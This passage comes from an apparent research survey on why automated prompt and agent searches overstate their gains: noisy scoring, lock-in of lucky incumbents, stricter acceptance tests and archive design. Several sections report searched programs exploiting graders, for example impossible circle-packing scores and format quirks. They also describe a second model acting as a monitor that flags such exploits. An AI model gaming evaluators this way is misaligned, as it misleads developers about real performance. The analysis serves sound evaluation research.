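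The same thing happened with a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, that started from a competent instruction. With 16 selection tasks, the reported gains were 14.8 points on TREC and 11.7 on Banking77, but the held-out changes were −1.5 and +0.2. With 256 tasks, the reported gains were 6.0 and 3.6, and the held-out gains were 4.6 and 2.0.

### Lock-in

Reusing the same tasks may have helped keep the loops from drifting downwards. An incumbent that won partly by luck keeps its inflated score for as long as the tasks stay the same. If that score is 13 points too high, a rewrite that is really 3 points better but has no such luck will look 10 points worse, and the loop will reject it, an effect Hu and Tang call lock-in.

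Their evidence for it is indirect. When a loop compared changes with an already selected incumbent, the measured gains of the accepted changes were 5.2 points too high on 16 tasks, while the model for new tasks would predict 9.7. We would expect this smaller overestimate if luck had raised the incumbent's score and made it harder to beat. But later rewrites can inherit some of that luck, which would make the incumbent easier to beat again, and the experiments don't separate the two effects.

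It is also unclear how many real improvements the loop misses because of lock-in. In the runs with held-out scores for every rewrite, 61% of first-round rewrites outscored the incumbent on the selection set, but only 1.7% of rewrites in rounds 11 to 20 did. On held-out items, 16% of all the late rewrites outscored the incumbent. Nearly all of those were ahead by less than 1.8 points, which is within the measurement error, so the loop may have missed many small improvements or almost none.

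Lock-in may have been useful, because most late rewrites were harmful. In one exploratory setting on TREC with three seeds, the loops used new selection tasks in every round. They accepted 33 changes instead of 16, and gained 14.4 points instead of 21.3. This suggests that refreshing the tasks doesn't necessarily help, but the evidence is weak because the loops with new tasks also had fewer valid rewrites to choose from.

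When an agent search keeps a single incumbent, a lucky score can lock that incumbent in, which makes a long run of rejections hard to interpret. AIDE² accepted only seven of its 99 rewrites, and some of the rejections could reflect a lucky incumbent rather than a lack of good ideas. Scoring the incumbent again on tasks that weren't used to select it would help distinguish the two explanations.

### More tasks or more candidates

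Hu and Tang also tested two widely used prompt optimisers. GEPA repeatedly rewrites a program's instruction in response to failures and returns the version with the best validation score. MIPROv2 first writes a set of instructions, then searches among them. Both select on a reused validation set, although neither is a greedy loop with one incumbent.

With 16 validation tasks and 1,000 evaluations, GEPA's validation scores implied a gain of 38.8 points on TREC, but the real gain was 19.2. On Banking77, the figures were 18.8 and 1.2. On GSM8K, the implied gain was 6.2 points, but the program got 0.9 points worse. With 256 tasks, the implied and real gains differed by at most 3 points. GEPA uses these validation scores internally, and its published results come from separate test sets.

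Yet the real gains were about the same with 16 validation tasks as with 256, probably because a smaller validation set leaves more of the budget for search. By 2,250 evaluations, GEPA had collected 91 programs with 16 tasks and only 9 with 256. In this case the extra candidates roughly made up for the noisier choice among them, but with 16 tasks the measured gain on TREC was 26.5 points larger than the real gain.

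MIPROv2 had nearly the same instructions to choose from in both conditions, so the comparison is cleaner. On TREC it gained 11.4 points with 256 tasks and 5.8 with 16, a difference that appeared with all five seeds. On Banking77 with 16 tasks, the programs it returned were on average 1.6 points worse than the starting program, although their validation scores implied a gain of 5 points.

A search can also set the number of tasks according to the noise. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?*, first score the starting prompt on 16 tasks to estimate the standard deviation $\sigma$ of a single task's score. They then use about $(\sigma/0.1)^2$ tasks for every comparison, with a minimum of 10 and a maximum of 30, to aim for a standard error of 10 points. On the noisiest benchmark, SuperGPQA, ten tasks would have given a standard error of about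 15 points. But using more tasks per comparison leaves fewer rounds of search. With a budget of 250 evaluations, the method can run 11 rounds with 10 tasks but only 4 with 25.

Their optimiser averaged 63.5%, against 61.5% for the best of the five others. It differs from the others in several other ways, including how it shows failures to the proposer, so the result doesn't isolate the benefit of adapting to noise.

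### Stricter acceptance

One remedy is to demand stronger evidence before accepting a change. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) does this with a betting test. The test runs the candidate and the incumbent on the same tasks and ignores those where both succeed or both fail. It starts with a stake of 1, multiplies it by 1.5 when only the candidate succeeds and by 0.5 when only the incumbent does, and accepts the candidate if the stake reaches 20. If the candidate is no better, each bet is fair or unfavourable, and the stake has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. This limit holds however many tasks are run, so the test can stop as soon as the stake reaches 20.

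The 5% limit applies to each candidate, not to the whole run, so 100 useless candidates could still lead to about five false acceptances. It also assumes that the candidate is chosen in advance and the tasks are new. Hu and Tang point out that the guarantee fails if developers pick the best of several rewrites before the test or reuse the tasks.

ZayxShawn tested PACE on small Qwen models that edit their own prompts. When no real improvement was available and the models' outputs varied at random, greedy acceptance made 13 to 21 changes per run on GSM8K, and 72% to 100% of them failed to raise accuracy on 120 separate problems. PACE averaged less than one change per run. The smallest model lost 4.9 points under greedy acceptance and none under PACE, though there were only three seeds. The largest model lost nothing under either rule, even though none of its greedy changes raised accuracy on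 the separate problems. The failures included changes that made no difference, so many were probably harmless.

In another experiment, the starting prompt contained one harmful instruction that the proposer could remove. PACE accepted only that removal. Greedy acceptance also accepted it, along with two or three other changes per run. A simpler paired test with a fixed number of tasks did as well as PACE here, so most of the benefit came from requiring clear evidence rather than from PACE's betting method.

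However, a strict test misses real but modest gains. PACE needs at least eight more wins than losses, which 16 tasks will rarely provide. In Hu and Tang's pre-registered runs on TREC with 16 tasks, a standard paired test at the 5% level gained 7.4 points less than greedy acceptance for the smaller model and 12.3 points less for the larger one. Averaged over all four settings, choosing a rewrite on half the tasks and confirming it on the other half ended 1.6 points below greedy acceptance, and a Bayesian rule calibrated on earlier runs ended 2.1 points below. Both differences could be due to chance.

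Those results don't show that the rules make bad decisions. On single decisions with 16 new tasks, the Bayesian rule did 0.77 points better than greedy acceptance, mainly because it accepted a change 8% of the time instead of 44%. It had no such advantage in whole runs with reused tasks, perhaps because lock-in already makes greedy acceptance strict, so a stricter rule mostly blocks the few changes worth having.

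### Correcting the report instead

PACE controls what enters the loop, but it doesn't correct the score that the loop reports at the end. SIREN, introduced in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), corrects that score. After the search ends, it freezes a shortlist of candidates and uses tasks that the search did not use. It splits these tasks in half ten times. Each time, one half determines how much weight each candidate gets and the other half supplies the scores. SIREN reports the average over the splits, with a confidence interval that accounts for the uncertainty in the choice of candidates. It can't undo a bad acceptance or recover a good candidate that the search rejected.

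In tests with eleven models on mathematics and law questions, reporting the top candidate's score overstated the reference value by 1.0 to 3.1 points on average, while SIREN's averages were within 0.2 points of it. This comparison favors SIREN because the reference is the expected result of SIREN's own weighting rule. That rule spreads weight very evenly, giving a candidate that scores 10 points higher than another only about 11% more weight. The reference is therefore close to the shortlist's average, and the top candidate may really be better than that. When the researchers compared each method with the quantity it is meant to estimate, the average errors were 0.22 points for the top score and 0.24 for SIREN.

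For a loop that ends with one incumbent, a simpler check is enough. Hu and Tang scored only the starting instruction and the current one on 64 items that the loop never used for selection. This took 128 evaluations, a tenth of the number that a loop with 16 selection tasks uses on its candidates. It removed the average bias of 10.8 points in the reported gain and cut the typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7. But the average real gain in those runs was 6.2 points, so while 64 items are enough to show that a reported gain of 15 points isn't real, confirming a gain of 3 points would take a few hundred.

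### Noise in searches over agents

All of Hu and Tang's loops edit instructions for tasks with short answers. Whole agents are likely to be noisier, because the same agent can take a different path on each attempt. *Feedback Over Form* (2026) describes an evolutionary search over pipelines of small models that write code. Each candidate was run once on 25 problems, so a single lucky problem was worth 4 points. The paper reports that scores fell by 5 to 7% when the researchers averaged five runs, and that the best pipeline did not come from the search with the highest score.

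*The Resolution Hypothesis* (Zeng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of noise in agent searches, with 1,030 runs across seven methods. Four evolve text such as prompts, skills (written advice for the agent to consult) or memories, and three, including Meta-Harness, evolve the harness. On 53 tasks from Terminal-Bench, the score of an unchanged agent typically varied with a standard deviation of 3.5 to 4 points. This includes only the variation from repeating the same tasks, and the small sample of tasks adds further error.

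The searches used 18 validation tasks, on which the same variation would be about 6 or 7 points. Over 16 runs of two of the text methods, validation gains grew to between 6.9 and 9.0 points. When the researchers scored the same agents eight times per task, the gains were between −3.2 and +0.4 points. The validation gains were thus almost entirely due to luck, and some of the selected changes may have made the agents worse.

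Zeng and colleagues conclude that proposers write useful changes but noisy evaluation fails to pick them out. They wrote 100 skills and tested each on ten tasks, 16 times per task. The best skill solved 57.5% of attempts, against an average of 49.2%. But 57.5% is the highest of 100 noisy results, and chance alone could produce a lead about as large. In a more careful test, they picked the best skill separately for each task and compared the result with what a pool of equally good skills would give. They found a real advantage of about 3.4 points.

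In a related test, common selection rules did no better than chance at picking the better of two skills. Most of those rules used only one attempt per skill, so the result is weak evidence about a search like the Darwin Gödel Machine, which scores its leading candidates on up to 200 tasks.

Some agent searches already measure their noise. *RRSI* (Xia, Han and colleagues, 2026) evaluates the unchanged starting design several times and uses the variation in its scores to set a noise band $\delta$. To be accepted, a new design must score no more than $\delta$ below the best score so far. This rule stops a series of small declines from adding up. It also lets a good design replace one that scored well by luck, which should reduce lock-in, but a design doesn't have to show that its gain is larger than the noise. RRSI improved scores on all six of its held-out task sets, but it also screens edits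 for benchmark-specific content and limits their cost, so we can't tell how much the noise band contributed.

### More tasks make a loophole more decisive

A larger evaluation has opposite effects on noise and loopholes. In the earlier example of 1,000 candidates, true quality had a standard deviation of 3 points and each candidate attempted 100 tasks, which gave noise of 5 points. With 400 tasks per candidate, the noise falls to 2.5 points, the winner's real lead over an average candidate rises from 5.0 points to 7.5, and the inflation in its score falls from 13.9 points to 5.2.

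If one of the 1,000 candidates is an otherwise ordinary design with an exploit that adds 20 undeserved points to its score, it is selected about 57% of the time with 100 tasks, because noise often lifts the best of the other candidates just as high. With 400 tasks, noise lifts few other candidates that high, and the design with the exploit is selected 96% of the time. The table also shows results for a smaller exploit and for the limit with no noise.

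| Tasks per candidate | Winner's inflation without an exploit (points) | Chance that a 10-point exploit wins | Chance that a 20-point exploit wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.9 | 7% | 57% |
| 400 | 5.2 | 26% | 96% |
| Unlimited | 0 | 54% | 99.9% |

When the 20-point exploit is present, quadrupling the number of tasks reduces the winner's expected true lead over an average candidate from about 2.8 points to 0.5. The extra tasks have the same scoring flaw, so they measure the exploit's undeserved score more precisely.

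The effect of evaluation noise depends on the size of the loophole compared with the real differences between candidates. Without noise, the best candidate that doesn't use an exploit scores 9.7 points above the average, so an exploit worth only 3 points would win about 2% of the time. Precise evaluation is therefore harmless if loopholes are small, but it favours exploits when they add more points than legitimate engineering can.

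The corrections for noise don't detect exploits. PACE would accept an exploit after eight tasks in a row that only the exploit passed. SIREN would report the exploit's high score with a narrow confidence interval if the new tasks came from the same benchmark, and a 64-item audit set would confirm the false gain.

Zeng and colleagues found a similar pattern in published results. Many reported gains were too small to distinguish from noise, but some benchmarks showed gains of 10 to 40 points. They looked for the single instruction most responsible for each gain and added only that sentence to the starting agent. Across 27 model-benchmark pairs, it reproduced a median of 90% of the gain. The sentence typically suited a quirk of the grader, such as accepting only one answer format. In SpreadsheetBench, for example, the grader did not calculate formulas and treated every cell containing one as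 empty.

Repairing the graders and rescoring the same agents reduced the median gain from 17.6 points to 0.8. Some of these agents did nothing wrong, since it is reasonable to give an answer in the format a grader accepts. But the gains came from fitting the grader, and they were easy to select because they were much larger than the noise. A gain far above the noise is good evidence that the score really changed, and it is also a reason to read the winning design before trusting it.

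## How do the number of candidates and the size of the archive change the risk?

"Archive size" can mean the number of candidates scored, stored, available as parents, or shown to the proposer. In one test in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, OpenEvolve scored about 1,500 programs per run and stored at most 25 at a time. It drew parents from those 25 and showed the proposer five stored programs alongside the parent.

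Each scored candidate is another chance for a design to rank first through luck or an exploit. Whether any sound design remains after an exploit wins depends on which designs the search stores. The choice of parents affects how many later designs copy the exploit, and the examples in the prompt affect how easily the proposer can imitate it.

### Scoring more candidates

In the running example, true solve rates have a standard deviation of 3 points and each score carries 5 points of noise. The best of 10 scores is expected to lie 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, rising to 2.51 for 100 scores, 3.24 for 1,000 and 3.85 for 10,000. The table shows how much the winner's score is inflated as a result when there are no exploits. The last two columns assume that one candidate in a thousand is an exploit, which either gets full marks or adds 10 undeserved points to an ordinary candidate's score.

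| Candidates scored | Winner's inflation (points) | Chance that a full-marks exploit wins | Chance that a 10-point exploit wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.6 | 1% | 0.6% |
| 100 | 10.8 | 9.5% | 2% |
| 1,000 | 13.9 | 63% | 7% |
| 10,000 | 16.5 | over 99.9% | 17% |

Each tenfold increase in the number of candidates adds 2.6 to 4.2 points of inflation. It also makes an exploit that earns full marks nearly ten times as likely to win, until its chance of winning approaches 100%. The 10-point exploit's chance rises more slowly because the best honest scores also rise.

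Legitimate gains from extra candidates can be very small. When Oved and colleagues sampled independent programs for their audit, the last doubling of the sample raised the best score by 0.00% on circle packing, 0.38% on PRISM and 0.44% on transaction scheduling. The largest gain was 3.63%, on Cloudcast. Doubling the sample also nearly doubles the chance that it contains a rare exploit.

The number of checks needed to catch exploits grows slowly with the number of candidates. An auditor can go through a run in order and inspect only the candidates that would take the lead. Among $N$ independent candidates, there are $1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1N$ of these on average, which is about 6 for 200 candidates and 10 for 10,000. Oved and colleagues audited their runs of 200 this way and needed about six checks per run. A run with many exploits needs more checks, because after the auditor rejects one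 exploit, the next may still beat the best sound program.

Under a fixed budget, testing more candidates also means testing each one on fewer tasks, which is why GEPA's pools ranged from 9 to 91 programs in Hu and Tang's experiments.

### Resampling with imperfect tests

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) studied a simpler form of this problem in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, before agent searches became common. They had models write programs repeatedly until one passed a benchmark's tests, then ran the passing programs on a much larger set of tests. Weaker models' passing programs were wrong more often, so some models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts.

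The share of wrong programs also rose with the number of attempts. Models solved the easy tasks in the first few attempts, and on the hard ones that remained, a wrong program was more likely to be the first to pass. Assuming a wrong program does four times as much harm as a correct one does good, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models in that comparison.

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives an exact formula for a related case. Suppose each candidate is correct with probability $p$, the tests accept correct candidates with probability $\tau$ and wrong ones with probability $f$, and the system picks at random among those accepted. With $N$ independent candidates, it picks a correct one with probability

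$$S_N=\frac{a}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^N\right),\qquad a=\tau p,\quad s=\tau p+f(1-p).$$

Suppose 5% of candidates are correct, and the tests accept all the correct ones and 2% of the wrong ones. With 10 candidates, the system succeeds 37% of the time, close to the 40% that perfect tests would give. With 100 candidates, it succeeds 72% of the time, against 99% for perfect tests, and further candidates barely help. A trial with few candidates can therefore make flawed tests look almost as good as perfect ones.

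For a single task, this success rate levels off but never falls. The reward in the earlier study could fall because Stroebl and colleagues penalized a wrong answer more than no answer, while Iyengar scores the two the same.

Agent searches usually pick the candidate with the highest score. Iyengar shows that, under this rule, the success rate approaches the share of correct candidates among those with the highest possible score as the number of candidates $N$ grows. Suppose one candidate in a thousand gets the highest possible score through an exploit and one in a hundred gets it by solving the tasks. If ties are broken at random, the chance of picking an exploit approaches 9% as the search grows. It approaches 100% only if no candidate can get the highest possible score without an exploit. A benchmark that good designs can fully solve is therefore safer to search on, in this respect, than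 one where they score at most 70%.

### Fewer independent tries than candidates

These formulas assume independent tries, but real tries have a lot in common. Iyengar cites Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which solves a mathematics problem 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, the model would solve 96% of them within ten tries. The estimate from its actual solve rates is 61%, because it almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

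In an agent search, many candidates are small edits of one another. Suppose 1,000 candidates consist of 100 families of ten near-copies, and each family has a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing an exploit. The chance that at least one candidate contains an exploit is then 9.5%, compared with 63% if all 1,000 candidates were unrelated. But ten near-copies still produce ten sets of random outputs, so they offer ten chances of a lucky score. The effective number of candidates is therefore smaller for exploits than for luck.

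Yu and colleagues tried to measure how many distinct designs a search had produced. They compared the code of 137 agent designs that Harmony Harness had written for BaxBench and grouped near-copies. A strict similarity threshold gave 112 groups, a looser one gave 30, and a still looser one gave 9. Most of the differences were in wording rather than program structure.

None of these is the effective number of tries. Only 31 of the 137 designs had scores, partly because the collection included intermediate edits that the search never evaluated. Among those 31, differences in code had almost no correlation with differences in score (0.03). Some pairs counted as identical under this measure had very different scores. Yu and colleagues conclude that a good measure would compare behaviour, such as which tasks each design passes.

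In *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design*, El, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2025) ran a search like Meta Agent Search on four question-answering benchmarks and recorded which training questions each design answered correctly. The designs often succeeded on the same questions, and they were more alike when the search based each new design on the best earlier ones. The main measure of similarity makes any two strong designs look alike, but a second measure showed the same trend.

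When an agent builds machine learning models, there can be a gap between the model it picks by validation score and the one that does best on the test. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) suggests that this gap grows with the number of different validation methods rather than the number of candidates submitted. The hypothesis is untested, but it would make sense because errors from a shared validation set partly cancel when candidates are compared, while errors from separate sets don't.

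### How an exploit multiplies

Suppose an exploit first appears as candidate 100 in a run of 200, and all its descendants inherit it. In a greedy search, it becomes the incumbent, so the remaining 100 candidates all descend from it. If the search instead stores every candidate and draws parents uniformly at random, an average of only one of the remaining 100 will descend from it. The chance that an exploit wins the final ranking is high in both cases, but the second search still has many sound designs to fall back on.

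Island searches fall between these extremes. The OpenEvolve settings in the test above had five islands with up to five programs each. The search drew 70% of parents from the top fifth by score and the rest from the other four fifths. If it applies that rule within an island of five, the top fifth is a single program. If that program leads because of an exploit, it would be the parent of at least 70% of the island's new candidates.

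The system arranges its five islands in a ring and copies the best programs to neighbouring islands every 50 candidates. An exploit could reach all five islands after two rounds of copying, or four if copies travel in only one direction. The islands therefore delay its spread by perhaps 100 to 200 candidates, which is useful if someone is checking the programs in the meantime.

Quality-diversity searches aim to collect many different good solutions. The most common method, MAP-Elites, sorts candidates into a grid by some feature of their behaviour and keeps the highest scorer in each cell. *Extract-QD Framework* (2025) describes the search as drawing parents uniformly from the grid. A design that exploits the metric and occupies one of 100 cells therefore produces only 1% of the next candidates, however high its score. But if its offspring land in other cells, they can replace designs that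 don't exploit the metric, so the grid slows the spread of an exploit but doesn't prevent it.

### Lucky scores in a quality-diversity archive

The optimizer's curse also applies within each cell of a grid archive. *Empirical analysis of PGA-MAP-Elites for Neuroevolution in Uncertain Domains* (2022) points out that MAP-Elites evaluates each solution only once, so a solution with a lucky score can replace a better one. Luck can also make a solution's behaviour look more unusual than it is and so put it in the wrong cell. According to *Enhancing MAP-Elites with Multiple Parallel Evolution Strategies* (2023), the standard method therefore produces archives that perform worse than their scores suggest on noisy tasks.

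In the running example, suppose the 1,000 candidates are split evenly among 100 cells, and a candidate's cell is unrelated to its quality. Each cell keeps the highest scorer of its ten candidates, and that candidate's score is on average 6.6 points too high. If the archive kept every candidate, the average inflation would be zero. Both archives have the same top scorer, with 13.9 points of inflation, so a more diverse archive doesn't make the final choice more reliable.

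One remedy is to evaluate every solution several times before it enters the archive, but this takes many evaluations. In *Fast and stable MAP-Elites in noisy domains using deep grids*, Flageat and Cully (2020) instead store several similar solutions and use them to estimate how good each one is. On an optimisation problem and two robot tasks, this made the search less sensitive to noise in the measured behaviour and needed fewer evaluations than the other methods. It probably wouldn't help against a loophole, because near-copies of an exploit would all score well and make the estimate look reliable.

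Harmony Harness keeps its pool of parents small. Each place in the pool weights functionality and security differently, and one new design can take over at most two places. This slows an exploit's spread among the parents. But Harmony Harness picks its final design from all the candidates it has evaluated, including those no longer in the pool. Keeping the pool small therefore doesn't reduce the number of candidates that could win by luck.

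### Removing exploits from the parent pool

Vesper, a program search introduced in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, tries to keep programs that exploit the evaluator from becoming parents of new programs. After scoring a program, it has a second language model read the code and judge whether the program solves the problem or exploits the evaluator, and it excludes flagged programs from the parent pool. The test problem was to pack 26 circles into a unit square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The best human result is a sum of 2.634.

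With gpt-5.2-codex as the proposer and detection turned off, the highest score was above $10^{10}$. This is impossible because a circle in a unit square has a radius of at most 0.5, so the sum of the radii cannot exceed 13. With detection on, the second model flagged 7.8% of programs in one setting and 16.6% in another. Even at the lower rate, a search has a 56% chance of producing an exploit among its first ten candidates, if they are independent. Most agent searches score more than ten candidates, so their small size would not protect them from a proposer like this.

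The number of candidates explains little here. OpenEvolve scored about 1,500 programs from the same model and its highest score was an ordinary 2.54, while Vesper produced an impossible score with about 450. Vesper's agents can edit files and run code in a copy of a repository that includes the evaluation code. That access may have made exploits easier to find.

It is less clear that removing exploits improved the search. With detection, the best valid packing scored 2.63599 or 2.63110, depending on whether the agents could read records of earlier attempts. Without detection, it scored 2.63599 in both settings after the researchers discarded every score above 3. The exploits in the parent pool did not stop the search from finding an equally good packing, perhaps because other islands still had sound programs.

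Detection also uses part of the budget. It flagged no programs from the cheaper gpt-5.1-codex-mini, but that model's best packing score fell from 2.63586 without detection to 2.62721 with it. Each setting had only two runs, so these small differences may be chance. Detection mainly helps by keeping the search from returning an exploit as its winner. A simple upper limit on the score would have been enough for this problem, but many exploits have plausible scores and would pass such a limit.

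### Showing the proposer earlier candidates

More examples do not necessarily help a proposer. El and colleagues showed the proposer either all earlier designs, only the seven hand-made starting designs, or the seven best designs so far. The table gives the average score of the winning design over four benchmarks, with three runs each.

| Designs shown to the proposer | Training score | Test score |
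|---|---|---|
| All earlier designs | 55.0 | 52.2 |
| Seven hand-made designs | 60.0 | 55.9 |
| Seven best designs so far | 60.3 | 55.2 |

Showing the search all earlier designs led to lower test scores than showing it none of the designs it had produced. Most of the difference comes from one benchmark, MGSM, where the scores were 41.2 with all earlier designs and 51.8 with none of the search's own. Showing the seven best designs gave the highest training score and the largest gap between training and test scores. We would expect this if the search were fitting the training questions more closely, but three runs are too few to establish a difference of about a point.

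Vesper's agents had optional access to a database of past attempts. The database did not clearly improve the best packing, but the share of flagged programs was 16.6% with it and 7.8% without it. The agents may have picked up ideas for exploits from the records. Agents with the database also spent only about 60% as many tokens on each program, so they may have worked less carefully. Again, there were only two runs.

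Scores can reveal information about the evaluator even if every candidate is worthless. Suppose the validation set has 100 yes-or-no questions and the proposer submits 100 random answer sheets. The best sheet will get about 62 or 63 right. If the proposer reverses the answers on every sheet that scored below 50 and then takes a majority vote on each question, the combined sheet will get about 79 right. It will still get only about half of any new questions right. A proposer that reads scores and combines candidates can overfit much more than the formula for picking the best of $N$ predicts.

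*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) addresses the same concern about agents that repeatedly query one validation set, and examines why ordinary machine learning research keeps the generalization gap small even though a large one is possible in principle. Ordinary proposers don't behave like the one in this example, so the example indicates how large the gap could get rather than how large it is likely to be.

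### Many short runs or a few long ones

A search can divide the same number of candidates among many short runs or a few long ones. *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) compared these splits using 40 runs of 200 candidates for each method and task, and found that no single split was best. On the PRISM task, with a tenth of the full budget, the EvoX method did best with 4 runs of 196 candidates, while OpenEvolve did best with 36 runs of 22.

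On transaction scheduling, which method appeared best depended on the number of runs. The table gives the average result of one run, the best result of 40 runs, and the number of transactions the best program placed.

| Method | One run | Best of 40 runs | Transactions placed |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvoX | 4,255 | 4,386 | 300 of 300 |
| OpenEvolve | 4,229 | 4,973 | about 255 of 300 |
| AdaEvolve | 4,766 | 21,277 | 3 of 300 |

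EvoX was the only method whose best program did the whole job, but it came last when each method could keep the best of 40 runs. AdaEvolve's lead in a single run may also be due to exploits, because two of its 40 runs ended on the three-transaction schedule. If both scored about 21,277, the other 38 averaged about 3,900, which is below both rivals.

Oved and colleagues see the exploit as an argument for more runs, because 40 runs exposed a flaw in the benchmark that one or three would usually miss. But more runs only help if someone inspects the winner. Their analysis found that AdaEvolve did best on this task with 38 runs of 40 candidates each. The analysis used the flawed scores, though, so this split may be best for finding the exploit.

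Splitting a search into separate runs limits how far an exploit can spread. The 69 copies of one exploit were all in one run, and most of the other runs were unaffected. In a single run of 8,000 candidates, nearly all later candidates could have descended from one early candidate that used an exploit.

### Larger budgets that helped

Longer searches can also produce better agents. In *Evo-Bench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), language models improve an agent design using 160 visible tasks, and the final design then runs on 448 held-out tasks. Qwen3.7-Max and GLM-5.2 each had budgets of 10, 15 and 20 rounds, with more time and steps at each level. Both models' final designs scored higher on the held-out tasks with each increase.

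This is encouraging, but it doesn't contradict the statistical argument. Going from 10 to 20 candidates raises the expected best score only from 1.54 to 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, and the chance that at least one candidate has an exploit found in one design per thousand only from 1% to 2%. The starting design had little more than a shell tool, so there were plenty of real improvements to find. Evo-Bench also relies less on selection because it tests the last design of a run instead of the one with the highest validation score.

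Each result comes from a single run, and at least one of the increases is hard to attribute to extra rounds. In the main experiment, Qwen3.7-Max stopped after 15 rounds although it was allowed 20. Raising the round limit from 15 to 20 should therefore not have affected its result, unless the time limit made a difference.

Huang and colleagues also think models often find a good design early and then damage it with later edits. Their evidence is that some models had high validation scores during the search but lower final scores on held-out tasks. Luck in the best validation scores would also contribute to this drop, and so could the different mixes of tasks in the two sets. Testing the earlier designs on the held-out tasks would show whether the later edits did harm.

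*AIRA_2* (2026) is more pessimistic about long searches in machine learning contests. It argues that using the same validation set to guide a search and choose the final model inevitably leads to overfitting as the search gets longer. The paper also points to bugs that inflate validation scores. Using a separate validation set for the final choice would not correct those scores if the same faulty code calculated them.

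## How does the strength of mutation change the risk?

In an agent search, the strength of mutation has three parts: how much an edit changes a candidate, which parts of the system it can alter, and how much information the proposer has about the evaluator. These can vary separately, so a search might allow complete rewrites but lock the scoring files, or allow only one-line edits by a proposer that has been given every test. Restricting one part may do little to reduce the risk from the other two.

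### Larger edits and noisy scores

Larger edits make real differences easier to tell from noise. If larger edits in the running example raised the standard deviation of true solve rates from 3 points to 6, the real share of the winner's lead would rise from 26% to 59%. The inflation in the best of 1,000 scores would fall from 13.9 points to 10.4.

The cost is that larger edits also do more harm on average. Arnold and Beyer, in *Local Performance of the (1 + 1)-ES in a Noisy Environment*, work out the balance for a simple evolution strategy, an older kind of search in which each candidate is a list of numbers. Each step adds a random amount to every number in the current candidate and keeps the result if it scores higher. This is greedy acceptance with one proposal per round. True quality depends only on the distance to a single best point. With very long lists and suitably scaled units, an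 edit of size $\sigma$ changes true quality by a normally distributed amount $q$ with

$$\mathbb{E}[q]=-\frac{\sigma^2}{2},\qquad \mathrm{SD}(q)=\sigma.$$

When a design can vary in many dimensions, a random edit moves it almost at right angles to the direction of the best point, and so farther from that point. Doubling the edit size therefore doubles the spread of outcomes but quadruples the average harm.

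The table applies their formulas to four edit sizes. The last two columns add noise with a standard deviation of 1 to every score. In one, the search rescores the parent at every step, while in the other, the parent keeps the score it had when it was selected.

| Edit size | Edits that really help | Gain per step, no noise | Gain, parent rescored | Gain, parent keeps its score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
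| 0.5 | 40% | 0.143 | 0.008 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 31% | 0.198 | 0.028 | 0.033 |
| 2 | 16% | 0.167 | 0.053 | 0.081 |
| 3 | 7% | 0.088 | 0.038 | 0.054 |

Noise raises the best edit size from about 1.2 to about 2. Only 16% of edits of size 2 actually help, but the larger size is better under noise because the edits that do help are easier to detect.

The last column also shows lock-in, since a parent's lucky score blocks many steps that only look like improvements. When the noise exceeds about 1.4, a search that rescores its parent every time gets worse on average unless its edits are very large, while one that keeps the old score never gets worse on average. This supports the guess that lock-in protected Hu and Tang's loops from harmful rewrites, although those loops reused the same tasks and this model draws fresh noise for each evaluation. Arnold and Beyer find that the parent's score usually ends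 up higher than is ideal, so rescoring occasionally may work better than rescoring every time or never.

Very small edits are a poor choice in a noisy search that keeps old scores. If an edit changes almost nothing, the new candidate is effectively the same design scored again. The best score slowly rises as these repeats accumulate, but true quality barely changes. A proposer that only rewords prompts could have this effect.

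Automatic control of the edit size can make the problem worse. A common rule in evolution strategies enlarges the edits if more than a fifth of recent ones succeeded and shrinks them otherwise. If the parent keeps its score and the noise exceeds about 0.47, no edit size succeeds a fifth of the time. The rule then keeps shrinking the edits, which eventually makes successes even rarer. In one simulated run with noise of 0.8, only two of the steps after the 500th brought a real gain. A language model that proposes more cautious edits after reading a long list of its rejected ones might have the same problem, but this is speculation.

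Edits can also be too large, especially if the search doesn't keep its parents. *Mutation Strength Adaptation of the (μ/μ_I, λ)-ES for Large Population Sizes* (2024) covers a strategy that replaces all its parents every generation. On the same kind of problem, this strategy makes progress only if edits stay below a certain size.

The exact formulas won't carry over to agent search, because a language model doesn't edit at random and can read a log and fix the fault it finds there. Most edits still don't help. In Hu and Tang's loops, 4 to 39% of later rewrites improved on the incumbent, and in the four searches over cosmology programs in *MadEvolve* (2026), about 27% of mutations raised the score.

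The theory also assumes that the parent and its offspring have the same amount of noise, so it doesn't account for loopholes in the evaluator. Developers usually check an evaluator on the starting design and a few variations of it. A complete rewrite may produce a kind of output that the test writers didn't consider. Larger edits also break more designs, and if the scores of broken designs vary more, some of those designs can get the highest scores in a long search.

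There is little direct evidence on this from language-model searches. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* describes three runs that differed only in the proposer's sampling temperature, where higher values make a model's output more varied. After corrections for exploits, the best programs scored 28.9 at a temperature of 0.7, 68.2 at 1.0 and 20.6 at 1.2. The run at 1.0 produced the best program but was also the only one of the three to end on an exploit. This is consistent with a trade-off between finding better programs and avoiding exploits, but there was only one run at each temperature. A much longer run at 0.5 also ended on an exploit, so a low temperature does not reliably prevent them.

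### Small changes in code, large changes in behaviour

The number of lines an edit changes is a poor predictor of how differently an agent will behave, so limiting that number may not prevent large changes in behavior. In the cache search, deleting five characters turned a program that discarded most of a model's working memory into one that discarded none of it.

An edit can also change much of the text but little of the behaviour. Among the 137 designs that Yu and colleagues compared, the average distance between two designs, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.42 when measured by sequences of words and 0.43 by whole lines, but only 0.16 by the structure of the code. They warn that random rewriting would score well on a measure of diversity based on text.

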